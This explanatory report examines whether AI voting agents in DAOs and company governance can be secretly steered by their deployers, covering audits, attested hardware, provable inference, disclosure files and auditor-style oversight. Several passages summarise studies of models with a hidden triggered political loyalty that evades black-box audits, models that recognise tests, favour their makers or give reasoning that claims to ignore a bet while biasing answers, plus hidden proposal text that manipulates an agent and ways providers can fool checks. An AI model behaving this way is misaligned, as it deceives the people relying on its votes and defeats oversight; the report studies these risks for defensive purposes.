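A loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances is harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme actions that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already seemed to hold extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of the intended situations and in at most 2.5% of similar ones where they were supposed to behave normally. Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty with direct questions and other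 prompts, giving the auditor different amounts of information.

| What the auditor knows | How often the prompts exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| What triggers the loyalty, but not whom it benefits | 0% |
| Whom it benefits, but not what triggers it | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |
| Both | 18% in the middle-sized model, against 4% to 8% when the auditor named other politicians |

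Knowing the beneficiary helped more than knowing the trigger. If a voting agent is steered, the likely beneficiary is the deployer, so the auditor needs to know what the deployer owns and owes, including any undisclosed positions.

The training data gave better clues. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate sampled training conversations by how concerning they were. When one in eight training conversations served to plant the loyalty, five of the seven top-rated conversations were of that kind. When one in 32 did, one of the three top-rated conversations was. These numbers are tiny, and conversations that encourage political violence are easier to spot than ones that slightly favour a supplier. An outsider would also need the deployer or developer to hand over the data.

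### The tested agent and the voting agent

A deployer can give the tester a clean copy of its agent and vote with a different one. Remote attestation, a computer chip's signed statement of which program it is running, could help show that the two copies are the same. But even if the tester examines the right agent, the test can't detect what the deployer does afterward, such as editing the agent's memory or having the harness submit a different vote from the one the agent chose.

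Sending test ballots through the same channel as real ones would reveal some steering. But companies and DAOs usually publish their ballots before the vote, so a deployer can check whether a ballot is real and steer the agent only on real ones.

The agent may also recognise a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and a deployer could write a similar instruction into a system prompt. Language models often suspect a test even without such an instruction. Finke and Casper found at least 23 answers in which Claude models raised this possibility, all about news that broke after the models' training data ended. A voting agent could become suspicious in the same way if it searches the web for an invented supplier and finds no trace of it.

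A test result that shows little bias is hard to interpret. For each of the four companies whose models favoured their maker, the newest and most capable model that Finke and Casper tested showed the least favouritism. The companies may have reduced the bias, or the newer models may have been better at recognising the experiment.

Asking the agent to explain its vote doesn't reliably reveal steering. In one of So and Imas's trials, a model concluded in its recorded reasoning that cutting the research programme would secure the chief executive's bonus, but added that the bonus should not be the main consideration. Its explanation to the chief executive mentioned the loss of the lead chemist and pressure on profits, but not the bonus. As So and Imas point out, this omission doesn't prove that the model meant to conceal anything, because a short explanation always leaves things out.

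Reading the agent's reasoning may not be enough either. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all the world's giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause depending on the answer. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly insisted that it would ignore the bet while lowering its estimate in steps from 54 million to 36 million, each time with a plausible reason, such as fewer spots per giraffe. The researchers measured the bias by reversing the terms of the bet and comparing the estimates.

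## Can hardware or cryptography prove the deployer did not interfere?

Testing an agent cannot rule out later interference, but some computer chips can prevent it. They run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and sign a statement identifying the program. In 2024, developers used such a chip to give an AI agent sole control of a social media account for a week. A deployer could give a voting agent sole control of its vote in the same way. This would rule out a secret override, but the agent's instructions could still favour the deployer.

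### What the chip signs

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area of a computer that the processor isolates, so even someone with full administrator rights cannot get in. This protects the program inside but doesn't prove to an outsider that the program is running in a TEE, because any program can display a message saying so.

Remote attestation provides the missing evidence, and it relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how a chip produces the statement:

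1. The chip computes a hash of the program as it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The program runs and gives the chip a hash of its input and output.
3. The chip signs both hashes with a key that the operator cannot reach. A chain of certificates links that key to the company behind the hardware, such as Intel or Amazon.

An outsider checks the signature, compares the measurement with a hash of the published program, and compares the second hash with the input and output they received. Most voters would leave these checks to someone else. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) summarises the standard framework, which separates the machine that produces the evidence from the verifier who checks it and the party who relies on the result. In a DAO, a security firm might be the verifier, and the members would rely on its findings.

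The evidence has limits even if every check succeeds. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes it as evidence that a machine was "launched with the approved software state". The strength of this evidence depends on the design of the TEE, whether the list of approved software is up to date, and trust in the chip's manufacturer.

### TEE_HEE's takeover of its own account

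On October 29, 2024, developers from the AI company Nous Research and from Flashbots' Teleport team released TEE_HEE, an agent that posted on X every 30 minutes and had its own Ethereum wallet. Nous Research explained that on popular AI accounts such as Truth Terminal, a person copied the model's answers and posted them. Followers could not rule out that this person was choosing or writing the posts. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who did impersonate their own agents for financial gain.

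The wallet was the easy part, because the sealed program could generate a private key and never release it. The X account was harder. Its developers knew the password, and anyone with access to the linked email address or phone number could have reset a new one. The program therefore took over the account in stages:

1. The developers gave it the login details of an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options, then changed the password to one it had generated inside the TEE.
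2. It logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the X account to the email account.
3. It removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
4. It obtained an access token so that it could post without using a browser.

The program requested its signed statement immediately after resetting the account's password. The statement contained a hash of the software and its settings, the name of the X account, the state of the hardware's security updates, and a chain of signatures leading back to Intel. The published program would submit the account name only after taking over the account, so a genuine statement containing that name was evidence that the takeover had happened.

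Phala's *truth of AI Agent* explains how an outsider could check all this. The chip kept a running hash of what the machine had loaded, including the operating system's files and a configuration file that named the agent's program. An outsider could recompute the running hash from the individual entries, compare it with the signed one, then download and inspect the named program.

Two links in this chain were weak. The operating system's build was not fully reproducible, so compiling the public source code might not have produced the exact file that was running. The configuration file contained passwords for outside services, so the developers could not publish it. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the claim it proves. It showed that a file with the right hash named the right program, but the rest of the file stayed hidden. If an agent read part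 of its system prompt from a hidden file like this, outsiders couldn't check that part.

### What the seal left open

TEE_HEE's makers admitted three gaps. The first was that the language model ran outside the sealed area. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, which passes them on to companies that host models, and the makers had to trust OpenRouter to run the right model. Someone who controlled OpenRouter could have written the posts.

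After seven days, the program also released the account's login details to the developers so that they could recover the account or move it to a new agent. The signed statement didn't change after that, but it no longer showed that the agent alone had control. The developers could also cut the power to the only machine at any time. A voting agent's deployer could do the same to block a vote, but not to reverse one.

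They left open a fourth gap, which matters more for voting. A sealed agent follows whatever instructions its deployer included before sealing it. If the system prompt contains "vote yes on Alder", the chip will still sign for the program. The makers wrote that an agent without proof of exclusive ownership is "just a sophisticated puppet". An agent with such proof can still do exactly what its deployer wants, if the deployer decides what that is before sealing the program.

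A deployer could also interfere through updates and memory. One developer told Hu and colleagues that the people behind a sealed agent can choose who authorises changes to it: a single key holder, a group of key holders or a DAO. If the deployer is the single key holder, the seal offers little protection against the deployer. The same developer described an experiment in which outsiders flooded an agent's feed with messages about a token until the agent believed it owned that token. A deployer could do this to its own agent from an anonymous account.

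### One vote, from fingerprint to signature

Take the earlier ballot on hiring the deployer's firm, Alder, under a mandate to choose the cheapest qualified bid, which is Birch's. A DAO that wanted as much proof as possible could require these steps:

1. Before the ballot opens, the deployer publishes on the blockchain a hash of the agent's entire system prompt, a hash of its program and the name of its model. If the prompt is confidential, the deployer adds a long random number before hashing, so that nobody can find the text by guessing.
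2. The sealed program starts and generates a key. The chip signs a statement containing the program's hash, the prompt's hash and the public half of the key, and members delegate their votes to the matching account.
3. When the ballot opens, the program reads it directly from the DAO's contract.
4. The model answers no to hiring Alder, and the program obtains proof of which model answered which prompt.
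5. The program signs the vote with its key, and the DAO's contract counts it.
6. After the vote, the deployer publishes the prompt and the random number, and anyone can check them against the hash.

| Step | Sense of independence it supports | What the deployer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish the hashes | Instruction | Write a slanted prompt and publish its hash |
| 2. Generate the key in the TEE | Custody | Switch the machine off, or change the program if it controls updates |
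| 3. Read the ballot from the contract | Judgement | Write the proposal itself, in words that sway the agent |
| 4. Prove the model and prompt | Instruction and judgement | Choose a model that tends to favour its side |
| 5. Sign the vote in the TEE | Custody | Hold the vote back |
| 6. Publish the prompt | Interest, but only by letting people look for a slant | Conceal its stake in Alder, so that nobody knows what to look for |

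A deployer with a spare key, as in the earlier example, may leave a vote alone only because it likes the result, and members can't tell from any voting record whether it would have replaced a vote it disliked. With the key sealed in, they don't need to know, because the deployer had no way to replace the vote.

The date of the hash determines how much it proves. If the deployer fixed the prompt, program and model in March and bought Alder in April, the purchase cannot have influenced the prompt. If it already owned Alder in March, it may have written a preference for experienced suppliers into the mandate to favor Alder. The DAO should also accept only one hash per agent. Otherwise the deployer could publish hashes of ten prompts and later reveal whichever suits it.

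Even with every step in place, the deployer might be able to run the model several times and submit only the answer it prefers. Suppose the model votes yes on Alder in 30% of runs. In five runs, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and that yes would come with a genuine proof. Grigor and colleagues distinguish authenticating an agent's outputs, which their system does, from independence from whoever runs the agent, which it does not yet achieve because that party can still delay, suppress or select outputs. A rule of one run per ballot would help, but only if restarting the machine doesn't erase the record of the first run. A safer method is to make the answer repeatable, either by always taking the model's most likely answer or by drawing the randomness from a public source that the deployer doesn't control.

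*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulated a simpler safeguard, which compares the hash of an agent's system prompt with the approved hash just before each run and blocks the run if they differ. The simulation ran this comparison in its own software and produced no signed statement, so the result would not convince an outsider who distrusted the operator. It also did not recheck any other agents the request was later passed to. If a voting agent asks a second agent to summarise the bids, the second agent's prompt needs a published hash too.

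### Checking which model answered

Step 4 is the hardest when the model runs on another company's computers, as TEE_HEE's did. Grigor and colleagues tested a method called Web Proofs. An independent notary joins the encrypted connection between the agent and the model's provider and signs a record of the exchange that it cannot read. The agent's operator can then show outsiders the request and the answer while hiding its password for the service.

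With the notary, the first message in a session typically took 15% to 80% longer, and by the 32nd message the exchange took roughly two to eight times as long. A trading agent using the method needed 5.8 seconds per decision. These delays hardly matter for a ballot that is open for a week. But the notary certifies only what the provider's server sent, so the provider could still use a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

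Outsiders can use statistics to look for such substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a check for models whose weights are public. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts to the provider, then uses its own copy of the model to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. After adjusting for the provider's settings, the auditor counts the answers that are still far too surprising. The provider charges less than $0.16 in total.

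When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the check detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services on OpenRouter at most 7% of the time. But it failed completely in one set-up, even with twice as many prompts. In that set-up, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, ran on its developer's own platform, and wrote 10% of the longer answers.

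This check suits a customer who suspects a provider of substituting a different model to save money. It would do little to protect a vote, because a substitution on one important ballot out of 200 would rarely stand out. It also treats a provider's default system prompt as a legitimate difference and adjusts for it, so it may well miss instructions added there, which are the most likely way for a deployer to steer a vote. A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model, according to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025).

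### Proving the calculation itself

A language model calculates its answer from its weights and the prompt. A provider can publish a commitment to the weights, similar to a hash, and later attach a proof to an answer showing that the committed weights produce it from the prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

Until recently this was far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. It also cites an estimate that another system, zkLLM, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a larger model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds for one run of the smaller model. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. One is FlashProve, which Anthropic developed with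 outside researchers. The other, presented in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), is for models with public weights.

| System | Model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| System cited in *DiFR* | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per run |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which it uses 16 billion per token | About 111 tokens per second |
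| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |

The figures give only a rough idea of the progress because they come from different hardware and some systems prove many tokens at once. In a fairer comparison, Solberg finds Sable 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token.

Generating a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer, but costs only 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Proofs for an agent that voted on 200 proposals of that length in a year would cost about $13, so a DAO has little reason not to require them. Each proof is large, at about 140 megabytes, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

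However, Sable proves the result of a slightly different model. It uses exact whole-number calculations instead of the usual arithmetic, which can vary with the hardware. On a standard text, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. A DAO should therefore test and approve the altered model, because it can verify only that model's votes.

FlashProve keeps the weights secret, so companies with closed models could use it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to show that a response came from the promised model rather than from a substitute or an attacker. A proved answer takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as an unproved one, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

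Solberg notes that FlashProve by default proves only one token, the model's most likely one, after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. A vote can be a single token, though this would be a serious limitation for a chatbot. Proving the most likely token would also prevent the deployer from rerunning the model until it gives the answer the deployer wants. The main difficulty is length, because the mandate and the proposal would both have to fit in 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words.

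*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) extends the idea to hidden system prompts. The provider commits to both the weights and the prompt, which keeps the prompt secret but makes any change to it detectable. To save time, the system checks only random samples of the work. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers that cut costs, and states explicitly that they do not protect against small changes to the output. If an agent wrote two hundred words of reasoning and then "no", the provider could change the last word to "yes" without failing the check.

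With public weights, a public prompt and exact arithmetic, a DAO might not need to rely on the deployer. Anyone with a suitable computer could calculate the agent's vote from the ballot, and the DAO could accept the vote from whoever first submitted it with a valid proof. The deployer then could not change or withhold the vote. But a biased prompt or model would produce the same biased vote on everyone's computer.

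### Who has the machine?

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to the machine, as the deployer often has, could forge a chip's signed statements. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. People who rely on these statements therefore also need evidence of who has physical access to the machine.

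*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review on Ethereum's research forum by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, compares several ways to provide it. Amazon and Microsoft sign statements that a sealed program is running on their own machines. When the review appeared, Google did this for a more restricted service but not for its standard sealed machines. Amazon's version does not encrypt the program's memory, so it does not protect against an Amazon employee with physical access.

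Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement scheme would let any hosting company sign for the machines it controls. This would give deployers options beyond the largest cloud companies, but Intel had not yet released the tools. Proof of Cloud, run by an alliance of blockchain projects, sends people to verify that a particular provider controls a machine. It doesn't need the provider's signature, but checking processors one by one is slow, and the project's public register was not yet searchable. Researchers are also working on open hardware designed to keep its keys safe even from someone who has the chip, but according to the review, this hardware is years away.

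One reader of the review asked whether it amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author largely accepted this for now, because an attacker at least doesn't have physical control of a machine in their data centres. This is a real improvement for a vote, since a cloud company usually doesn't care who wins a DAO's contract unless it is bidding to run the servers itself.

Kazakhstan's SKAI would need a different host to benefit from signed hardware statements. It runs on a supercomputer owned by one of the sovereign wealth fund's companies, so any statement that machine signed would come from hardware the deployer controls.

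## What should deployers disclose, and who should check?

Sealed hardware can show that nobody has changed an agent since a certain date, but not what the deployer owned on that date or why it chose the mandate. The deployer has to disclose those things, and somebody else has to check them. Nobody can see whether company directors and financial auditors judge freely either, so stock exchanges, legislators and regulators look at the directors' and auditors' ties, their pay and who can remove them.

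### How the law judges a director

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires most of a listed company's directors to be independent. The board must determine that each of these directors has no material relationship with the company, and some ties rule a person out automatically. A director is not independent if, in the past three years, they worked for the company or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months, apart from directors' fees and some pension payments. The same applies if they work for a firm whose yearly business with the company recently exceeded $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is greater. Owning many of the company's shares does not disqualify a director, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management.

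Delaware's legislature built on these tests in 2025. If the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the exchange's criteria, courts now presume the director is disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not a party. Under the Delaware Code, a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome it.

The first ruling on the new presumption, Ayers v. Foley, came in June 2026. A shareholder of the title insurer Fidelity National Financial had sued over a grant of shares to its chairman, arguing that other directors were too close to him to object. According to Horvath, Siegel and Wang, in *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty*, the alleged ties included a decade of fees from other boards connected with him and joint investments in sports teams such as the Vegas Golden Knights. The court held that these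 ties were not enough without facts showing, for example, that the fees mattered to a director's finances.

A presumption like this depends on honest answers. Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025) quotes the Council of Institutional Investors, an American investors' association, objecting that the exchanges' tests generally rely on questionnaires in which directors voluntarily disclose their ties. The tests can therefore miss conflicts that directors leave out.

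Shareholders can try to check by inspecting company records. Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello (2026), in *New Day, New Rules*, explain that shareholders who meet certain conditions can inspect the questionnaires and the board's minutes. To see emails, they must prove a "compelling need" with clear and convincing evidence. If a Delaware board relied on an AI adviser, a shareholder who wanted to read the adviser's system prompt would probably have to meet the same standard, because a prompt doesn't obviously fit any category of records open to inspection.

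An AI agent would pass all the NYSE's automatic tests for director independence, because it has no employer, salary or relatives and has never sold the company anything. But passing would show nothing about its independence, because the relevant ties are its deployer's. If Samruk-Kazyna's managers configure SKAI, for example, it is about as independent of them as one of their employees would be, and the NYSE does not count employees as independent directors.

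Directors and agents differ even more in who can remove them. A Delaware company's shareholders can vote a director out, usually without giving a reason, but its chief executive cannot remove one. A deployer can delete an agent whenever it likes, or keep the agent's name and account and rewrite its mandate. Andrew Hall raised a similar objection to the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. In an interview for Gilson's *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (2026), he argued that a document the company can change at will "is not an effective safeguard".

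### What auditors can teach

The rules for auditors are a better model for voting agents. An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays for the work and may dislike the result. Under the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, adopted in 2000, auditors are not independent if they are in fact biased, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they could not judge impartially. The SEC added the second condition because people can usually assess a state of mind only from external facts.

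The agent's deployer owns Alder, the firm that the DAO is voting on whether to hire. A reasonable member who knew this, and knew that the deployer could edit the system prompt, would doubt the agent's impartiality on that ballot even if the agent were honest. The same member might not object to the agent voting on a new logo, so by this standard an agent can be independent on some ballots but not others.

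American and European rules also limit managers' power over a company's auditor. Under eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, a committee of independent directors appoints, pays and oversees the auditor, and its members may not accept consulting fees from the company. The EU's audit directive, in the version on EUR-Lex (2026), allows a company to dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include a disagreement about accounting. If the auditor leaves early, the company and the auditor must both explain why to a public authority.

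A DAO could write similar terms into its contract with a deployer. The members would pay for the agent and appoint it for a fixed term. During that term, the deployer could repair the agent or replace a retired model, but it could not rewrite the mandate in response to a vote it disliked. It would also have to tell the members the reason for every change.

### The disclosure file

The members could enforce such a contract only if they had a record of what the deployer did. The table lists what that record should contain.

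| Entry | Steering it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The full system prompt, including the mandate, with a dated log of changes | A private instruction, or an edit just before a ballot | A slant that reads like a neutral rule |
| The exact model version and any extra training | A switch to a model that favours the deployer's side | A loyalty hidden in the model's weights |
| Everything the agent read for each vote, including its memory | One-sided reports or planted notes | A relevant document that the agent never received |
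| Every override, rerun and shutdown, with reasons | Votes that the deployer replaced, selected or held back | Steering through the prompt, or a power that the deployer has not yet needed |
| Who holds the voting key and who can update the program | An arrangement that lets the deployer vote in the agent's place | A secret copy of the key |
| The deployer's stake in each item on the ballot | Votes that depart from the mandate in the deployer's favour | Friendships, promised favours and stakes in other people's names |
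| Other agents under the same control | Several delegates that act as one bloc | Agents that the deployer runs under another name |

The entries are most useful when read together. Suppose the file shows that the deployer bought Alder on January 10. On February 2 the deployer added a preference for suppliers that had already served the DAO, giving a recent server failure as the reason. On March 3 the agent voted to hire Alder instead of Birch, the cheaper bidder, and cited the new preference. The purchase, the edit and the vote would each look ordinary alone, but together they give the members a reason to ask whether the server failure really prompted the edit.

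The members could also test whether the edit changed the vote. With the model version, both mandates and the documents from the file, they could run the March ballot 40 times under each mandate. If the agent voted yes twice under the January mandate and 38 times under the February one, the edit almost certainly changed the vote. The test would not show why the deployer made the edit, because a deployer worried about server failures could have made the same one.

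The entry on stakes needs a low threshold. Alder's contract would be worth $110,000 a year, far below the $1 million at which the NYSE's automatic test for business ties begins to apply. A DAO could require the deployer to report any potential gain or loss of more than, say, $1,000 from a particular item. The calculation should include borrowed tokens and side contracts, since a deployer's visible tokens can suggest that it would benefit from an outcome that would actually hurt it.

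The deployer writes most of the file itself and can leave things out. But an omission is easier to prove than a motive, as in the SEC's case against Deutsche Asset Management. A DAO lacks the SEC's legal powers, but it could require a deposit that the deployer loses if it conceals a stake. If concealment would earn the deployer a profit G, and the members have a probability p of discovering it, the deposit D needs to satisfy

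pD > G, or D > G/p.

For a profit of $20,000 and a 25% chance of discovery, the deposit would have to exceed $80,000. That assumes the deployer keeps its profit and cares only about money. A smaller deposit might be enough for a deployer with a reputation to protect.

### A vendor's audit trail

Some companies already build tools that record the reasons for each vote. One of them, Proxywise AI, helps institutional investors apply their own voting policies. Its two founders and an adviser describe the system in a March 2026 article, *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis* (Koster, Kaltenböck and Bos), but give no error rates.

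The system first turns the client's written policy into explicit rules with criteria, thresholds and exceptions. For each item on a ballot, it finds the relevant parts of the company's filings and works out which rules apply. It recommends a vote only after these steps, an order that the company behind the system hopes will prevent an early conclusion from influencing the choice of evidence. If the policy is ambiguous or information is missing, the system refers the item to a person. The record lists the rules behind each recommendation and quotes the filings word for word. If a user overrides a recommendation, the system also records the user's reasons.

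Such a record would let outsiders answer many questions about an agent's vote. Someone who suspected a private instruction could look for votes that no rule explains, and someone who suspected overrides could count them by type of proposal. Readers could easily compare quotations with the original filings. But they couldn't tell from a quotation what the system left out, and the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the vote.

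Translating a policy into rules may also change it. Proxywise's software turns the client's prose into rules, so a mistake or slant in the translation would affect every later vote, even though each vote could still be traced to a rule. Users can also save an override as a precedent for similar cases. This is a sensible way to teach the system, but one self-interested override could then influence many future votes that nobody overrides.

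In 2026 Proxywise ran two pilots alongside the clients' existing processes, one with an asset owner and one with a large asset manager. Koster and colleagues report that recommendations could favour shareholders' proposals more than the client's past votes would suggest, often because of broad wording in the policy. To correct this, the company adds examples and precedents and tests the system against past votes. That makes sense for a client that was happy with its past votes, but a deployer could use the same method to tune an agent towards any result it wanted, so the file should include these examples as part of the mandate.

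Votes can be inconsistent with each other even when each one is fully explained. SHARE, a Canadian organisation that advises investors, gives the example of the proxy adviser ISS, which supported a climate-related proposal at Bank of America in 2024, noting that two similar banks had already adopted such measures. In 2025 ISS opposed the same proposal because only two had done so. Each explanation is reasonable, and the inconsistency is apparent only when someone compares them. SHARE recommends audits that compare fund managers' votes with their public commitments.

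Outsiders can also try to reproduce votes. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) gave an AI model ISS's guidelines, and it matched ISS's recommendations on 75% of shareholder proposals. A written policy can therefore leave many votes unexplained, at least when a different reader applies it. With an AI agent, a checker could use the same model, prompt and documents and should get a much closer match. Few deployers of voting agents have disclosed as much as the *Pilot Service* website, which offers recommendations based on the same research and publishes its prompt structure and the versions of its model and tools.

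### Members, auditors or regulators?

| Checker | Access | Incentive | Power to compel records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voting body | Public votes and whatever the contract promises | Its members bear the loss, but each bears only a small part | None beyond the contract, though it can withdraw its votes |
| A paid auditor | Private prompts and logs, if the contract allows | Depends on who hires and pays the auditor | None of its own, but it can refuse to approve the file |
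| A public regulator | Potentially everything within its jurisdiction | Public duty, subject to politics and limited staff | Subpoenas and penalties |

A DAO's members have the most to lose, but each has little reason to check. Alder's bid is $10,000 a year higher than Birch's, but a member with 1% of the tokens bears about $100 of that and probably won't spend a day reading logs to save it. Members can still act on general dissatisfaction, as Arbitrum's did when they declined to renew Event Horizon's loan.

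An auditor can read a confidential prompt without publishing it, and has the time and skill to run tests. The danger is that the deployer chooses and pays the auditor. In 1999, consulting and similar services made up about half the revenue of the five largest American accounting firms, up from 13% for the largest firms in 1981. The share of these firms' public audit clients that paid them more for such services than for the audit roughly tripled in two years, to 4.6%. The SEC considered banning auditors from selling any other services to their audit clients, but instead banned only some services and made most companies disclose what they bought.

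The general test for auditor independence in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) includes whether a service gives the auditor a conflicting interest or has the auditor checking its own work. By the same reasoning, a firm that wrote an agent's mandate should not audit the agent.

Lee and Souther also found a possible sign of such a conflict among proxy advisers. Their AI model disagreed with ISS more often at companies that disclosed using a governance consultant, which they read as consistent with companies trying to influence recommendations. But companies with unusual or difficult proposals may be more likely to hire consultants, so the pattern alone does not show that anyone bought a favourable recommendation.

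A regulator can demand records that a deployer would rather keep private, although the demand may end up in court, as the SEC's did with ISS. Regulators need independence too. The EU's audit directive requires funding for audit oversight to be secure and free from undue influence by the supervised firms. Kazakhstan's government owns the fund that runs SKAI, so a government regulator there would have trouble checking it independently.

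A DAO's best option is probably an auditor whom the members choose and pay, and whom the deployer cannot dismiss. The auditor would see the whole file, test the agent and publish its conclusions. A court or regulator could step in if the auditor found evidence of fraud. Audit committees in the United States must let employees report accounting concerns anonymously, according to eCFR. A voting agent's auditor could likewise accept anonymous reports from the deployer's engineers, who may be the only people who know about a secret edit.

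### What the law already requires

American investment advisers that vote for clients have the clearest duties. The SEC's 2003 rule requires them to have written policies for voting in their clients' best interest and for dealing with material conflicts. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* adds that an adviser should investigate enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. An adviser that used an AI agent would therefore have reason to check what the agent had read.

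In January 2026, Brian Daly of the SEC encouraged advisers to consider AI for proxy voting but warned that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). Daly was giving his opinion in a speech, not announcing a new rule. Daly (2026) also noted in the speech how much effort it takes to override a default setting. A person who can reverse an agent's vote may therefore rarely do so, even if the adviser's policy gives them the final decision.

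These duties do not require advisers to publish an agent's system prompt or logs. They apply to votes on clients' securities, so they may not cover a deployer that votes with a DAO's tokens.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about records. High-risk AI systems must log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. That could be too short for a dispute over a vote at last year's annual meeting. The Act also probably doesn't class most voting agents as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to influence how people vote in elections and referendums, but does not mention votes by shareholders, boards or DAOs.

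The high-risk duties have also not taken effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A separate requirement that people know when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2026. Under that requirement, users of a voting agent would learn that they are talking to a machine, but not whose instructions it follows.

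Regulators can also penalize deployers for false advertising. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for misleading claims about their use of AI. The SEC found that Delphia had falsely claimed that its AI used clients' data to make investment decisions. Later that year the US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged that the company had not tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

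A company that sold an "independent" voting agent without evidence of its independence might face a similar complaint, though much would depend on the wording. If the company claimed that only the agent can cast its vote, a regulator could disprove the claim by finding a second key. A bare claim of independence would be harder to disprove, because the company could later say that it meant independence from proxy advisers or from human error. A detailed disclosure file would give regulators and customers specific statements to check, which is one reason some deployers may prefer not to publish one.

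### The case against full independence

Event Horizon did not want its agents to act on their own, and few DAO members would disagree. A vote usually belongs to somebody, and an agent that answers to nobody has no obvious claim to cast it. This is a reason to keep the agent under the control of its user rather than its deployer, because it can hardly represent the user if the company running it can secretly change its vote.

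Safety is a better reason to let the deployer intervene. Suppose a sealed agent controls 10% of a DAO's votes and nobody can stop it. A thief submits a proposal to move the treasury to a new account, with hidden text that persuades the agent to vote yes. The deployer notices within an hour but cannot intervene. Hall's experiments with altered proposals show that this kind of manipulation sometimes works.

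An agent that nobody can stop is also hard to hold to account. Shareholders can remove a careless director, and a court can order the director to pay damages, but an agent has no money or career to lose. If the agent votes independently, its deployer could truthfully say that it had no control over the vote. Members might then have nobody to sue, though a court could still hold the deployer responsible for releasing the agent.

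A deployer may also have good reason to keep the mandate secret. If an agent's published rules favour proposals with two outside reviews, applicants will obtain two friendly reviews. However, secrecy protects a mandate only for a while, because people can infer the rules from enough votes. It can also hide a rule the deployer has added for its own benefit. The deployer could publish a hash of the mandate and show the text to the auditor at once, then publish the text after a few months so that members eventually learn about any slanted rule.

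A compromise is to keep the override and publish every use of it, as Event Horizon promised to do when it froze agents. This would make some steering much easier to detect. Suppose an agent casts 200 votes in a year and its deployer overrides four of them. The deployer has a stake in 10 of the 200 items, and three of the four overrides concern those items. If the overrides had nothing to do with the stakes, the chance of this would be about 1 in 2,800. The explanation could still be innocent, because a responsible deployer would check large contracts most carefully, and those may also be the ones in which it has a stake. But members would know to ask about those three votes, which they could mistake for the agent's own errors if the overrides weren't published.

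Publication also has weaknesses. A deployer that wants to avoid attention can edit the agent's prompt instead of overriding its votes, so the log has to cover prompt edits as thoroughly as overrides. A log with no overrides or edits may mean only that the deployer liked every vote. A notice published after the contract is signed may come too late.

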